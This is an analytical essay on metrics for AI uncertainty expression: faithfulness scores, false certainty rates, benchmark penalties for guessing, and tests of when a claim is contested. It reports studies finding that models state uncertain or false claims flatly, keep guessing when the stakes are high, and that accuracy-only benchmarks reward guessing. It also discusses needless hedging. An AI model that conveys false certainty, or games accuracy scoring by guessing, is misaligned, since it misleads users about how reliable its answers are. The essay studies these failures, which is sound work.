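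A score based on the absolute difference between a probability and the outcome rewards exaggeration. F compares wording with confidence instead, so wording always scores best when it matches the confidence.

Among models that never hedge, averaging F over many answers gives the more confident ones higher scores. Every claim such a model makes has a decisiveness of 1, so F equals the model's confidence. A model with an average confidence of 95% scores 0.95 and one with an average of 60% scores 0.60, although neither adjusts its wording. To remove this effect, Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The evaluator sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, averages F within each bin, and gives every bin equal weight. Five answers at 15% confidence count as much as five hundred at 95%, and a model that never hedges scores 0.5 no matter how often it is confident.

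The paper gives 0.5 as the score for random wording too. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) calls 0.5 the worst case for wording unrelated to confidence, and describes a score of 0 as wording that runs opposite to confidence. The definition doesn't bear this out. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the scores are:

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
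|---|---|
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1.00 |
| Every answer sounds like a coin flip (0.5) | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness drawn at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Decisiveness always 1 | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness is 1 minus confidence | 0.50 |

(Random wording scores 0.5 only if it jumps between complete certainty and complete denial.)

The coin-flip model's hedges carry no information, yet it scores 0.75 on cMFG, higher than every model that Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reject uniform hedging because it gives no signal about any particular answer. Reports of cMFG should therefore also include the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which would show that the coin-flip model's hedges are uninformative.

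### Faithful to the model or faithful to the evidence

F tests whether the wording matches the model's own confidence. Readers usually care more about whether it matches the evidence, and wording can match either one without matching the other.

Suppose the rent-control assistant learned about Catalonia only from texts that repeat Monras and Montalvo's result, and so is 100% confident in it. The flat wording of sentence 4 would then get a perfect F of 1, although the published research is split. Yona, Geva and Matias call confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them.

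In the reverse case, a weaker model also states flatly that rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers. If 9 of its 20 repeated answers contradict this, its confidence is 55% and F is only 0.55. Yet the claim has broad research support, so the flat wording suits the evidence. The reader gets a well-founded belief, but partly by luck, because the same habit of writing flatly despite low confidence would lead the model to state a falsehood on another question.

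Yona, Geva and Matias argue that developers should pursue faithfulness to the model because it is achievable. To eliminate confident errors by refusing to answer, a model must separate its true answers from its false ones. Current confidence measures do this only moderately well, with AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

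Hedging keeps correct answers that refusing would discard. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers, refusing them all loses about 60 correct answers, while hedging them all keeps those 60 and warns the reader that any of the answers could be wrong. The model can do this without identifying which answers are false, because it only has to express in words a confidence signal it already contains.

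The argument is persuasive for simple factual questions, and the paper limits itself to those, explicitly excluding contested claims. It is much less useful for a dispute like the Catalan one, since a model that has absorbed one side's view can report its confidence faithfully and still mislead. The argument also assumes that the model has a definite internal confidence for the wording to match. An example in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes this doubtful. A small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths problem, but its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) resembled those of an uncertain model. Unhedged wording would match the consistency of its answers but not the uncertainty suggested by its activations.

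### What models do with hedges

The early results were poor. In 2024 Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged, and their cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Prompting them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated uncertain ones without hedging. *MetaFaith* (2025) reported similar results for later models, with scores near or below 0.5 by default and gains of up to 0.2 from prompting.

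Ghafouri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using political claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated. Their assertiveness scores agreed well with human impressions but were only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. When that certainty was low, the model's explanations were markedly too assertive.

One possible objection to these studies is that they impose human meanings on the hedges. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 80%, the word would still inform readers who knew about that pattern. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's confidence across all sentences containing a given hedge. They also treated "no hedge" as a marker.

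Within one dataset, each hedge indicated a fairly stable level of confidence. GPT-5's average confidence when using a hedge in half of the data predicted its confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.11. Across datasets the error rose to 0.26, so a reader who had learned from trivia questions how confident GPT-5 is when it says "perhaps" would misread the word elsewhere. Different hedges also indicated nearly the same confidence, even though the models' confidence in individual answers ranged widely.

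The ranking of hedges looked more consistent, but for most of the models Liu and Cohan report, this depended on including the "no hedge" category. When they removed it, the average correlation between datasets in the order from least to most confident fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, kept its ranking. On this evidence, readers can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly".

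### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working that is full of doubt and self-correction. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) checked whether those expressions track the model's confidence from step to step. They estimated confidence from token probabilities, from internal activations, and by restarting the model ten times at each step and counting how many continuations agreed with the original.

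The results depended heavily on how confidence was estimated. On the same text, QwQ-32B scored 0.76 with token probabilities and 0.67 with repeated continuations. Averaged over models and tasks, the correlation between a whole trace's decisiveness and its confidence was 0.63 by the token measure and 0.10 by the continuation measure. A claim that a model's wording is "faithful" therefore means little unless the evaluator states which confidence measure was used.

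Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, this training reduced the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while the model's confidence, measured from its activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Some of the added hesitation may be harmless, because "wait, let me check that" in the middle of a calculation is a step in the work and does not necessarily express doubt to the reader.

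These scores are not comparable with the 2024 ones because Gani and colleagues averaged them differently. They found that reasoning models use only a narrow range of confidence, which leaves many of the ten bins empty, so they averaged over the range each model actually uses. This brings back some of the effect the bins were meant to remove. A model whose measured confidence is always high can score well while hardly ever hedging. On competition mathematics, for example, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.91 with an average decisiveness of 0.97 and an average activation-based confidence of 0.94.

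### Whether models act on the confidence they state

If a model's stated confidence reflects something real in the model, it should affect what the model does when errors are heavily penalized. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer and none for declining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With confidence *c* and penalty λ, answering has an expected value of *c* − (1 − *c*)λ, so a model should answer only if *c* is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 points and 99% for a penalty of 100.

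The models almost never declined to answer. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, far below the threshold for answering, and its choices matched the rule only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The paper concludes that models often know they are uncertain but fail to act on it. The failure to act is well supported, but the evidence that models know they are uncertain is weaker. Wang, Zhou and colleagues show that applying the rule to the models' stated confidence would have avoided large losses, and they take this as a sign that the stated confidence is useful. But every model would still have scored below zero, while a model that declined every question would have scored zero, so most of the gain could come from answering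 fewer questions. The stated confidence was also badly calibrated on these questions, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85.

Training can make a model's expressions of doubt match its results more closely. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to end its answers with a confidence figure *p*. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier penalty, so the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

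In a second version, the model learned to write a marker for "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Leaving aside an extra penalty for repeating the marker, the model scores higher on average by using it whenever its chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The reward thus gives the marker a definite meaning, which ordinary hedges lack. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%, so about two in five still had no warning.

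Both rewards depend on whether the answer was correct, not on the model's own confidence. They directly train the model to match the certainty of its wording to its accuracy, but only on questions with known correct answers.

### The "Polite Liar" argument

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that calibration research has been measuring the wrong thing. The argument draws on the philosophy of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying something. Someone who asserts a claim without qualification implies that they are in a position to know it. Calibration scores compare a system's probabilities with outcomes but don't measure how the system expresses those probabilities, so a perfectly calibrated system can still mislead its users by stating uncertain claims without qualification.

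DeVilling's example is a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so its calibration error on those answers is zero. But it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time without warning.

The faithfulness score detects this failure. Each answer has a decisiveness of about 1.0 and a confidence of 0.7, so F is 0.7 and the whole shortfall is overstatement. An evaluator could also detect it with ECE by using each sentence's decisiveness in place of the hidden confidence. The expressed confidence is then 100% and the accuracy 70%, which gives an ECE of 0.30. DeVilling's objection is sound against calibrating a number that users never see and then calling the system trustworthy, but not against calibration as a method, which works equally well on the confidence that the wording conveys.

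DeVilling's standard, which F does not measure, is that the force of an assertion should match the evidence for it. A model that is sure of a popular misconception and states it flatly gets full marks on F but fails this standard. The paper proposes dividing the average confidence of the wording by the average support in the evidence, with 1 as the ideal, but this lets errors in opposite directions cancel. A response with one claim at a decisiveness of 1.0 and support of 0.5, and another at 0.5 with support of 1.0, gets a perfect ratio although the first claim is overstated and the second understated. Averaging the absolute gaps, as F does, would avoid this. Quantifying the evidence is harder, and DeVilling concedes that nobody has a good way to do it. Overlap with trusted sources depends on which sources the evaluator picked, and counting citations may reward padding.

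The paper, which reports no experiments of its own, attributes unhedged wording to training from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and tend to prefer the more confident one. Yona, Geva and Matias cite evidence that this stage makes models more overconfident, but add that models rarely express doubt even before it, because the text they learn from is written in an authoritative tone. Changing what raters reward might therefore not be enough to make models express doubt.

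Another of DeVilling's examples shows a limit of any score for decisiveness. A student asks what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and the model's confidence is 40% in invasion by the Sea Peoples, 30% in climate change, 20% in a systems collapse and 10% in other theories. An answer that flatly names the Sea Peoples gets an F of 0.4. "Possibly the Sea Peoples" gets a perfect 1 if readers take it to mean 40%. DeVilling's preferred answer also names the rival theories and explains that historians disagree, but it can't score any higher, because F measures only how firmly an answer states the claims it contains.

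## False certainty rate

The faithfulness score compares a system's wording with its own confidence, so a system that is confident in a false claim and states it without hedging gets a perfect score. A false certainty rate is meant to catch such cases. Reasonable versions of this rate differ mainly in their denominators.

### Four definitions

The evaluator first labels each claim as flat or hedged, for example by setting a cut-off on the decisiveness scale. Three of the four versions then require a verdict on whether each claim is true, while the other requires a judgement on whether it is settled. A claim is unsettled if it is contested or lacks the evidence to justify flat wording.

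| Version | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of flat claims | Flat false claims ÷ flat claims | When the system sounds certain, how often is it wrong? |
| Flat share of errors | Flat false claims ÷ false claims | When the system is wrong, how often does it give no warning? |
| Flat errors per claim | Flat false claims ÷ all claims | How many unmarked errors are there in a hundred claims? |
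| Flat share of unsettled claims | Flat unsettled claims ÷ unsettled claims | When the evidence doesn't settle a matter, how often does the system write as if it did? |

A reader deciding whether to check a confident-sounding sentence needs the error rate of flat claims. A developer who wants to know whether hedges work as warnings needs the share of errors that are stated flatly. For example, the model that Guo, Gu and colleagues trained to mark its uncertainty left 41% of its wrong answers unmarked. Someone estimating how many unmarked errors a system will produce can use the number of flat errors per claim.

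One measure is the share of unsettled claims that a system states without qualification. An evaluator can use it on unresolved disputes because it doesn't require knowing which claims are true. It also counts a claim that the system stated flatly on thin evidence and that later proved true, since the evidence didn't justify the wording.

These versions give very different results for the rent-control answer. The accuracy grader found no false claims in it, so its error rate of flat claims and its flat errors per claim are both 0. Its flat share of errors is undefined because there are no errors. But its two unsettled claims, the San Francisco estimate and the Catalan claim, are both flat, so its flat share of unsettled claims is 100%.

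### How the denominator reverses a ranking

Suppose two systems make 100 claims each.

| | Flat and true | Flat and false | Hedged and true | Hedged and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| System B | 34 | 6 | 46 | 14 |

A's flat claims are wrong 10% of the time (8 of 80) and B's are wrong 15% of the time (6 of 40), which favours A. But B states only 30% of its errors flatly (6 of 20), compared with 80% for A (8 of 10), and flat errors make up 6% of B's claims, compared with 8% of A's. Either vendor could therefore accurately advertise a lower false certainty rate than its rival by choosing which measure to report.

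Flat errors per claim equal the error rate of flat claims multiplied by the share of claims that are flat. For A that is 10% × 80% = 8%, and for B it is 15% × 40% = 6%. B's rate is lower because it makes half as many flat claims, although each one is more likely to be wrong.

B has a lower flat share of errors than A because it makes twice as many errors and most of them are hedged, which enlarges the denominator. If B made 20 more hedged errors, its flat share of errors would fall from 30% to 15%.

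None of these three rates measures whether the hedges are on the right claims. A's hedged claims are false 10% of the time, the same rate as its flat ones, so its hedges don't help a reader judge which claims are more likely to be false. B's hedged claims are false 23% of the time and its flat claims 15%, so its hedges help a little. If an evaluator publishes the four counts, readers can calculate any of these figures.

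### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident errors to how developers train and test models. The same four researchers, three of them from OpenAI, developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

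Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but some facts follow no pattern, so it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. In their simplified setting, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

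This result doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product, because later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *c*, answering earns *c* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises its expected score whenever *c* is above zero.

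Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, the guesser gets 64 points and gives 36 false answers. The model that abstains ranks lower, with 60 points, even though it gives no false answers.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as simply right or wrong.

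The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is harder to show that these scores are the main reason models guess, since the researchers didn't train one model under two scoring systems and compare the results. The authoritative tone of the training text and human raters' preference for confident answers also encourage guessing, and better benchmarks wouldn't change either.

### A penalty for wrong answers

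The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, as in the test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Answering is then worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). To set this threshold at *t*, an evaluator uses a penalty of λ = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% confident, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of zero.

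An equivalent version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess scores higher on average than abstaining only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The choice of *t* depends on how much harm an error would do. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. One recent scoring rule, the "net score", adds a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each error, which sets the threshold at 50% for every question.

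Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that includes its scoring rule. Evaluators can use open rubrics to test whether the same model guesses when errors carry no penalty and holds back when they are heavily penalized. When the rubric included an instruction to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. The researchers concede that closed rubrics, which omit the scoring rule, are closer to ordinary use because people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions.

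The penalty rule also applies to Systems A and B if a hedged claim counts as an abstention. With a 3-point penalty, A scores 72 − 24 = 48 and B scores 34 − 18 = 16. B scores higher than A only if the penalty is more than 19 points (*t* above 95%), where both scores are far below zero. The rule favours A because it gives B no credit for 46 true hedged claims, many of which a reader might find useful.

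### Error and abstention rates

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models released in 2025, all of which now have newer successors. They ran the models on SimpleQA without mentioning any penalty and published two scores for each, one with no deduction for errors and one with a one-point deduction per error. The first score is the share of questions answered correctly, the difference between the two is the share answered wrongly, and the rest are abstentions.

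| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |

How the models compare also depends on whether errors are counted per question asked or per answer given. Claude Opus 4.5 makes nearly as few errors per question as Gemini 3 Pro, but its error rate per answer is close to those of GPT-5 and Grok 4, and it ranks last in accuracy. The researchers used default settings and caution that this was not a controlled comparison of the models. The questions are also obscure (one is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president), so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models make errors in everyday use.

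Claude Opus 4.5's abstentions may look excessive, but the same data suggest that most were reasonable. When the question told it to make its best guess every time, its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%. Those 9 extra points came from the 33% of questions on which it had abstained, so its guesses there were right only about 27% of the time. At that rate, a guess pays only if the penalty is below about 0.37 points. (This is a rough estimate, since the instruction could also have changed its other answers.)

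The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. This fits the finding by Wang, Zhou and colleagues that models keep answering when their own stated confidence is too low to justify it.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject this method because it lowers accuracy by seven points. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, it raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

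None of the figures in the table is strictly a false certainty rate, because the grading has categories only for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A wrong answer that begins "I would guess" counts the same as one stated without hedging. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt such tests to hedged wording.

One of their examples shows why that would be difficult. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (the Production Guild of Great Britain), and all three invented an answer. ChatGPT wrote that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, and Claude gave what they "most commonly" stand for. A scorer that searches for qualifying words might count both replies as hedged, but neither qualification warns the reader that the expansion could be wrong.

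### Flat claims on disputed questions

An evaluator can count errors on SimpleQA because each question has one accepted answer, but on disputed questions the evaluator has to measure how certain the answers sound. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that search the web, including "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. The test includes 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies.

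A language model splits each answer into statements and labels each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. A language model also rates how confident the whole answer sounds, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators on 100 answers. An answer counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and gets a 5. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues combined the two conditions because they saw no good way to decide how much confidence any given question deserves.

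| System (August 2025) | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Copilot has the best overconfidence score, with no answers in the most confident tone. It also has the worst record for one-sidedness, and nearly always presented only one side of a debate. Perplexity's ordinary search mode did much worse than its deep research mode. More than 83% of the ordinary mode's answers to debate questions were one-sided and over 90% were rated very confident, so at least 73% were both.

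The measure is lenient towards long answers, because a single opposing statement is enough to make a report two-sided, and GPT-5's deep research reports averaged about 142 statements over the whole test. It can also be too harsh, because some questions ask for only one side. For example, a system that lists reasons when asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels has done what the user asked. The score also doesn't account for whether the evidence is divided, so a one-sided, confident answer to a question that research has largely settled would count as overconfident.

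In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to build an automated auditor that finds patterns in a model's behaviour without reporting too many false ones. In one of their five tasks, the auditor, a Gemini model, looks for subjects on which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, states disputed claims as settled fact.

The auditor proposes a subject, such as the causes of historical collapses, and writes 20 questions about it. A program then checks each answer against a list of hedging words and counts it as unhedged if it contains none. The auditor tests whether the unhedged rate is above 33%, and can return to promising subjects with new questions until it has used 600 questions in total. It found about 12 such patterns per run on average, and nearly all of them held up on 100 new questions each. Asking GPT-4o-mini to describe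 its own habits produced 7.5 patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up.

The 33% baseline is poorly justified. Madras and colleagues say in the auditor's instructions that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, but calibration doesn't imply that figure. Allowing a model to answer a third of the questions without hedging would be lenient if every question were truly contested, but could be too strict if the auditor's list included settled questions.

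Suppose 40 of 100 questions on a controversial subject have well-established answers. A model that hedges only on the other 60 has behaved perfectly, but its unhedged rate is 40%, which is above the baseline. A model that hedges on all 40 established answers but answers 30 of the 60 disputed questions without hedging has an unhedged rate of 30%, which is low enough to pass.

Counting hedge words causes other errors. A single "may" gets a long answer counted as hedged, even if the answer states the disputed claim flatly. An answer that describes two schools of historians and attributes a view to each might contain no listed hedge. These weaknesses matter less for the paper's purpose, which is to compare auditing methods, not to establish how overconfident GPT-4o-mini is. Using the 33% limit as a standard for AI systems would require a much better argument for it.

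### Asserting only what can be publicly justified

A much stricter standard would allow no unwarranted flat claims where the stakes are high. Jülich (2026) argues in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that in such settings an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a "certificate", meaning grounds that the public can inspect and challenge. The certificate might combine cited records with a calculation that others can check. Without one, the system must return "Undetermined" and give a reason.

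The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only once someone has constructed a proof of it. Jülich adapts this into the principle that a speaker has to show the basis for a claim and can't assume the claim is either true or false. "Undetermined" therefore describes the state of the public evidence, not the claim's truth, and the label can change as new evidence arrives.

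Jülich's rule differs from a confidence threshold. Under the penalty rule with *t* = 0.75, a model that is 76% confident should answer and doesn't have to show any grounds, whereas under Jülich's rule even a model that is 99.9% confident must abstain if it can't show any. He accepts that probabilities can contribute to a certificate but denies that they can replace it. His main concern is democratic, since citizens can't examine or contest a verdict given without reasons, even if the system that issued it is well calibrated.

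He also gives a logical argument for the third status. If a system must answer every question in its scope with yes or no, and every answer needs a valid certificate, then the system must be able to settle all of those questions. If it can't, forcing it to choose guarantees that some of its verdicts will have no grounds.

The obvious objection is that the rule would silence a great many useful answers. Jülich defines high-stakes domains as those in which outputs can affect public deliberation, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests, and advises treating unclear cases as high-stakes. That would cover much of what people ask chatbots. The results from *DeepTRACE* give a rough idea of the cost. If a certificate required only one listed source that supports the statement, GPT-5's deep research mode would lose about 12.5% of its relevant statements, Gemini's 54% and Perplexity's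 97.5%. (These figures are uncertain, because the automated judgements of support correlated with human ones at only 0.62.)

Replacing an unsupported statement with "Undetermined" often improves an answer, but it can withhold useful information when the evidence is good but incomplete. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be better off with "probably, but check with a pharmacist". The label also doesn't distinguish a claim with almost no support from one that falls just short of the standard of evidence.

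Leaving a person without an answer also does harm, which the penalty rule can include. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and no answer loses 1. Answering at confidence *c* is then better when *c* − 3(1 − *c*) > −1, which is true when *c* is above 50%. Without the penalty for not answering, the threshold is 75%.

A defender of the rule could reply that it forbids only categorical verdicts, so a system might still set out the evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader. That answers much of the objection, but the system would then rely mostly on hedged wording and need a standard for how strong its hedges should be. A certificate doesn't guarantee agreement either. Both Catalan teams published their methods and results for anyone to inspect, so whether either finding qualifies as "Asserted" depends on the evidential standard someone chose in advance.

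### Needless hedging

A system that hedges every claim never states a false one as certain, but it understates the evidence for well-supported claims. For example, "Rent control may lower rents in the homes it covers" is a poor summary when most research finds that it does.

An evaluator can catch this by reporting both the share of unsettled claims that a system states without hedging and the share of settled claims that it hedges. The second rate measures needless hedging. Suppose four systems each make the same 100 claims, 60 settled and 40 unsettled.

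| Behaviour | Flat share of unsettled claims | Hedged share of settled claims | Difference in hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always hedges | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Hedges 38 unsettled and 45 settled claims | 5% | 75% | 20 points |
| Hedges 32 unsettled and 6 settled claims | 20% | 10% | 70 points |

The last column is the share of unsettled claims that the system hedges minus the share of settled claims that it hedges. It is zero for any system whose hedging doesn't depend on the evidence, and 100 points for one that hedges every unsettled claim and no settled ones. Because it gives false certainty and needless hedging equal weight, it shouldn't replace the two rates. A medical service might prefer the system with a 5% flat share despite its needless hedges, while a reader who wants a quick summary of established research would not.

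For factual questions with known answers, an evaluator can classify claims as true or false instead of settled or unsettled. System A hedges 20% of both its true and its false claims, a difference of zero. System B hedges 57.5% of its true claims and 70% of its false ones, a difference of 12.5 points. B's hedges are slightly informative, but it hedges more than half of its true claims. Some of those hedges may have been justified, since a claim can be true while the evidence for it is still weak. Classifying claims by whether the evidence settles them avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which claims are settled.

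Pairing the rates would also remove the need for a fixed baseline like the 33% in the audit by Madras and colleagues. The auditor could ask each model about disputed and settled questions from the same field. A model that answers without a hedge on 40% of the disputed questions and 90% of the settled ones fails the 33% test, even though it hedges far more often on the disputed ones. A model that answers without a hedge on 30% of each kind passes the test, but its hedges don't help readers tell which questions are disputed.

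## When a claim is contested and what weight each side is owed

To judge whether a system hedges in the right places, an evaluator first has to sort claims into settled and contested ones. A claim is best called contested when a named reference community, such as housing economists or the voters of a state, is divided on it for reasons its members can state. This is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything doubtful, disliked or political. The community has to be named because economists can largely agree on a claim that divides voters. Requiring reasons excludes noise, such as survey answers ticked at random.

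### Uncertain, unpopular, value-laden and ambiguous claims

A claim can be uncertain without being contested. For example, forecasters might all agree that there is a 50% chance Boston's average rent will rise by more than 3% next year. Readers then need that probability, and calling the claim contested would wrongly suggest that the forecasters disagree.

An unpopular claim can be close to settled among experts. *On Teaching Controversy*, a book review in Education Next, gives evolution and global warming as examples. The book under review distinguishes topics that divide only the public from topics that also divide experts, and it recommends that teachers stay neutral only on the second kind.

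Some value judgements aren't contested. No survey or experiment could prove the moral claim "slavery was wrong", but a system that wrote "some people believe slavery was wrong" would falsely imply that the claim is in dispute.

"Rent control stops construction" is ambiguous because rent control laws vary widely. UCLA Anderson Review describes a universal 3% cap that St. Paul, Minnesota, enacted in 2022. Construction dropped by about 80%, and the city later exempted everything built after 2004. Elsewhere, a state cap may allow increases of up to 10% a year. One person thinking of St. Paul and another thinking of the 10% cap may seem to disagree when both are right. Specifying which law the claim is about removes the ambiguity and sometimes resolves the dispute.

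### Four tests of whether a question is open

Philosophers of education have argued since the 1970s about which questions teachers should leave open. They call teaching directive if the teacher aims to persuade pupils of an answer, and non-directive if not. An AI system faces a similar choice between stating a claim as fact and attributing it to those who hold it. The tests proposed for deciding which questions teachers should leave open apply fairly well to this choice too.

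Under the behavioural test, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Anyone can apply the test by counting, without judging who is right. But it classes far too many questions as controversial. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, notes that it would permit a 2014 assignment in which California eighth-graders examined whether the Holocaust had happened, since some people deny it. The test also has no threshold for how many people must disagree.

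Under Robert Dearden's epistemic test, from 1981, a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Its premises are that people sometimes disagree for bad reasons, that on some questions the evidence and arguments leave more than one answer defensible, and that only those questions are open. Michael Hand became the test's best-known defender with a 2008 article, and in *Revisited* (Hand, 2025) he answers one of the objections raised since then.

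Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two arguments for the test that he finds in Hand's work. The first is that pupils who see a teacher stay neutral on a well-supported view will conclude that evidence doesn't settle questions. Tillson replies that they may think the teacher wants them to work out the answer themselves. The second is that persuading someone of a view the evidence doesn't settle requires non-rational means. Tillson disagrees because a teacher can give grounds that make a belief reasonable even though rejecting it would also be reasonable. He keeps the test for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong does serious damage, such as the claim that smoking greatly raises the risk of cancer.

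Bertucio's more fundamental objection is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and on moral questions people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A ruling that a question is closed then reflects the assumptions of whoever makes it, and the epistemic test becomes the behavioural one, with the majority (or the loudest) deciding. Bertucio concedes that the problem is smaller for empirical questions, where better instruments and experiments do settle disagreements. Dearden himself saw that serious people can disagree about whether a matter is controversial at all, and he had no solution.

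Under the political test, a moral question is open if the public values of a liberal state, such as its commitment to basic rights, neither commend nor condemn an answer. The premise is that a state should not take sides on private matters. Hand objects that this is a sound limit on coercion but a poor guide to teaching (Aldridge, 2026, *Reading Task*). The state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, yet schools rightly encourage healthy eating. Some liberal philosophers would still restrict teaching to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson argues that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself (2023, *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*).

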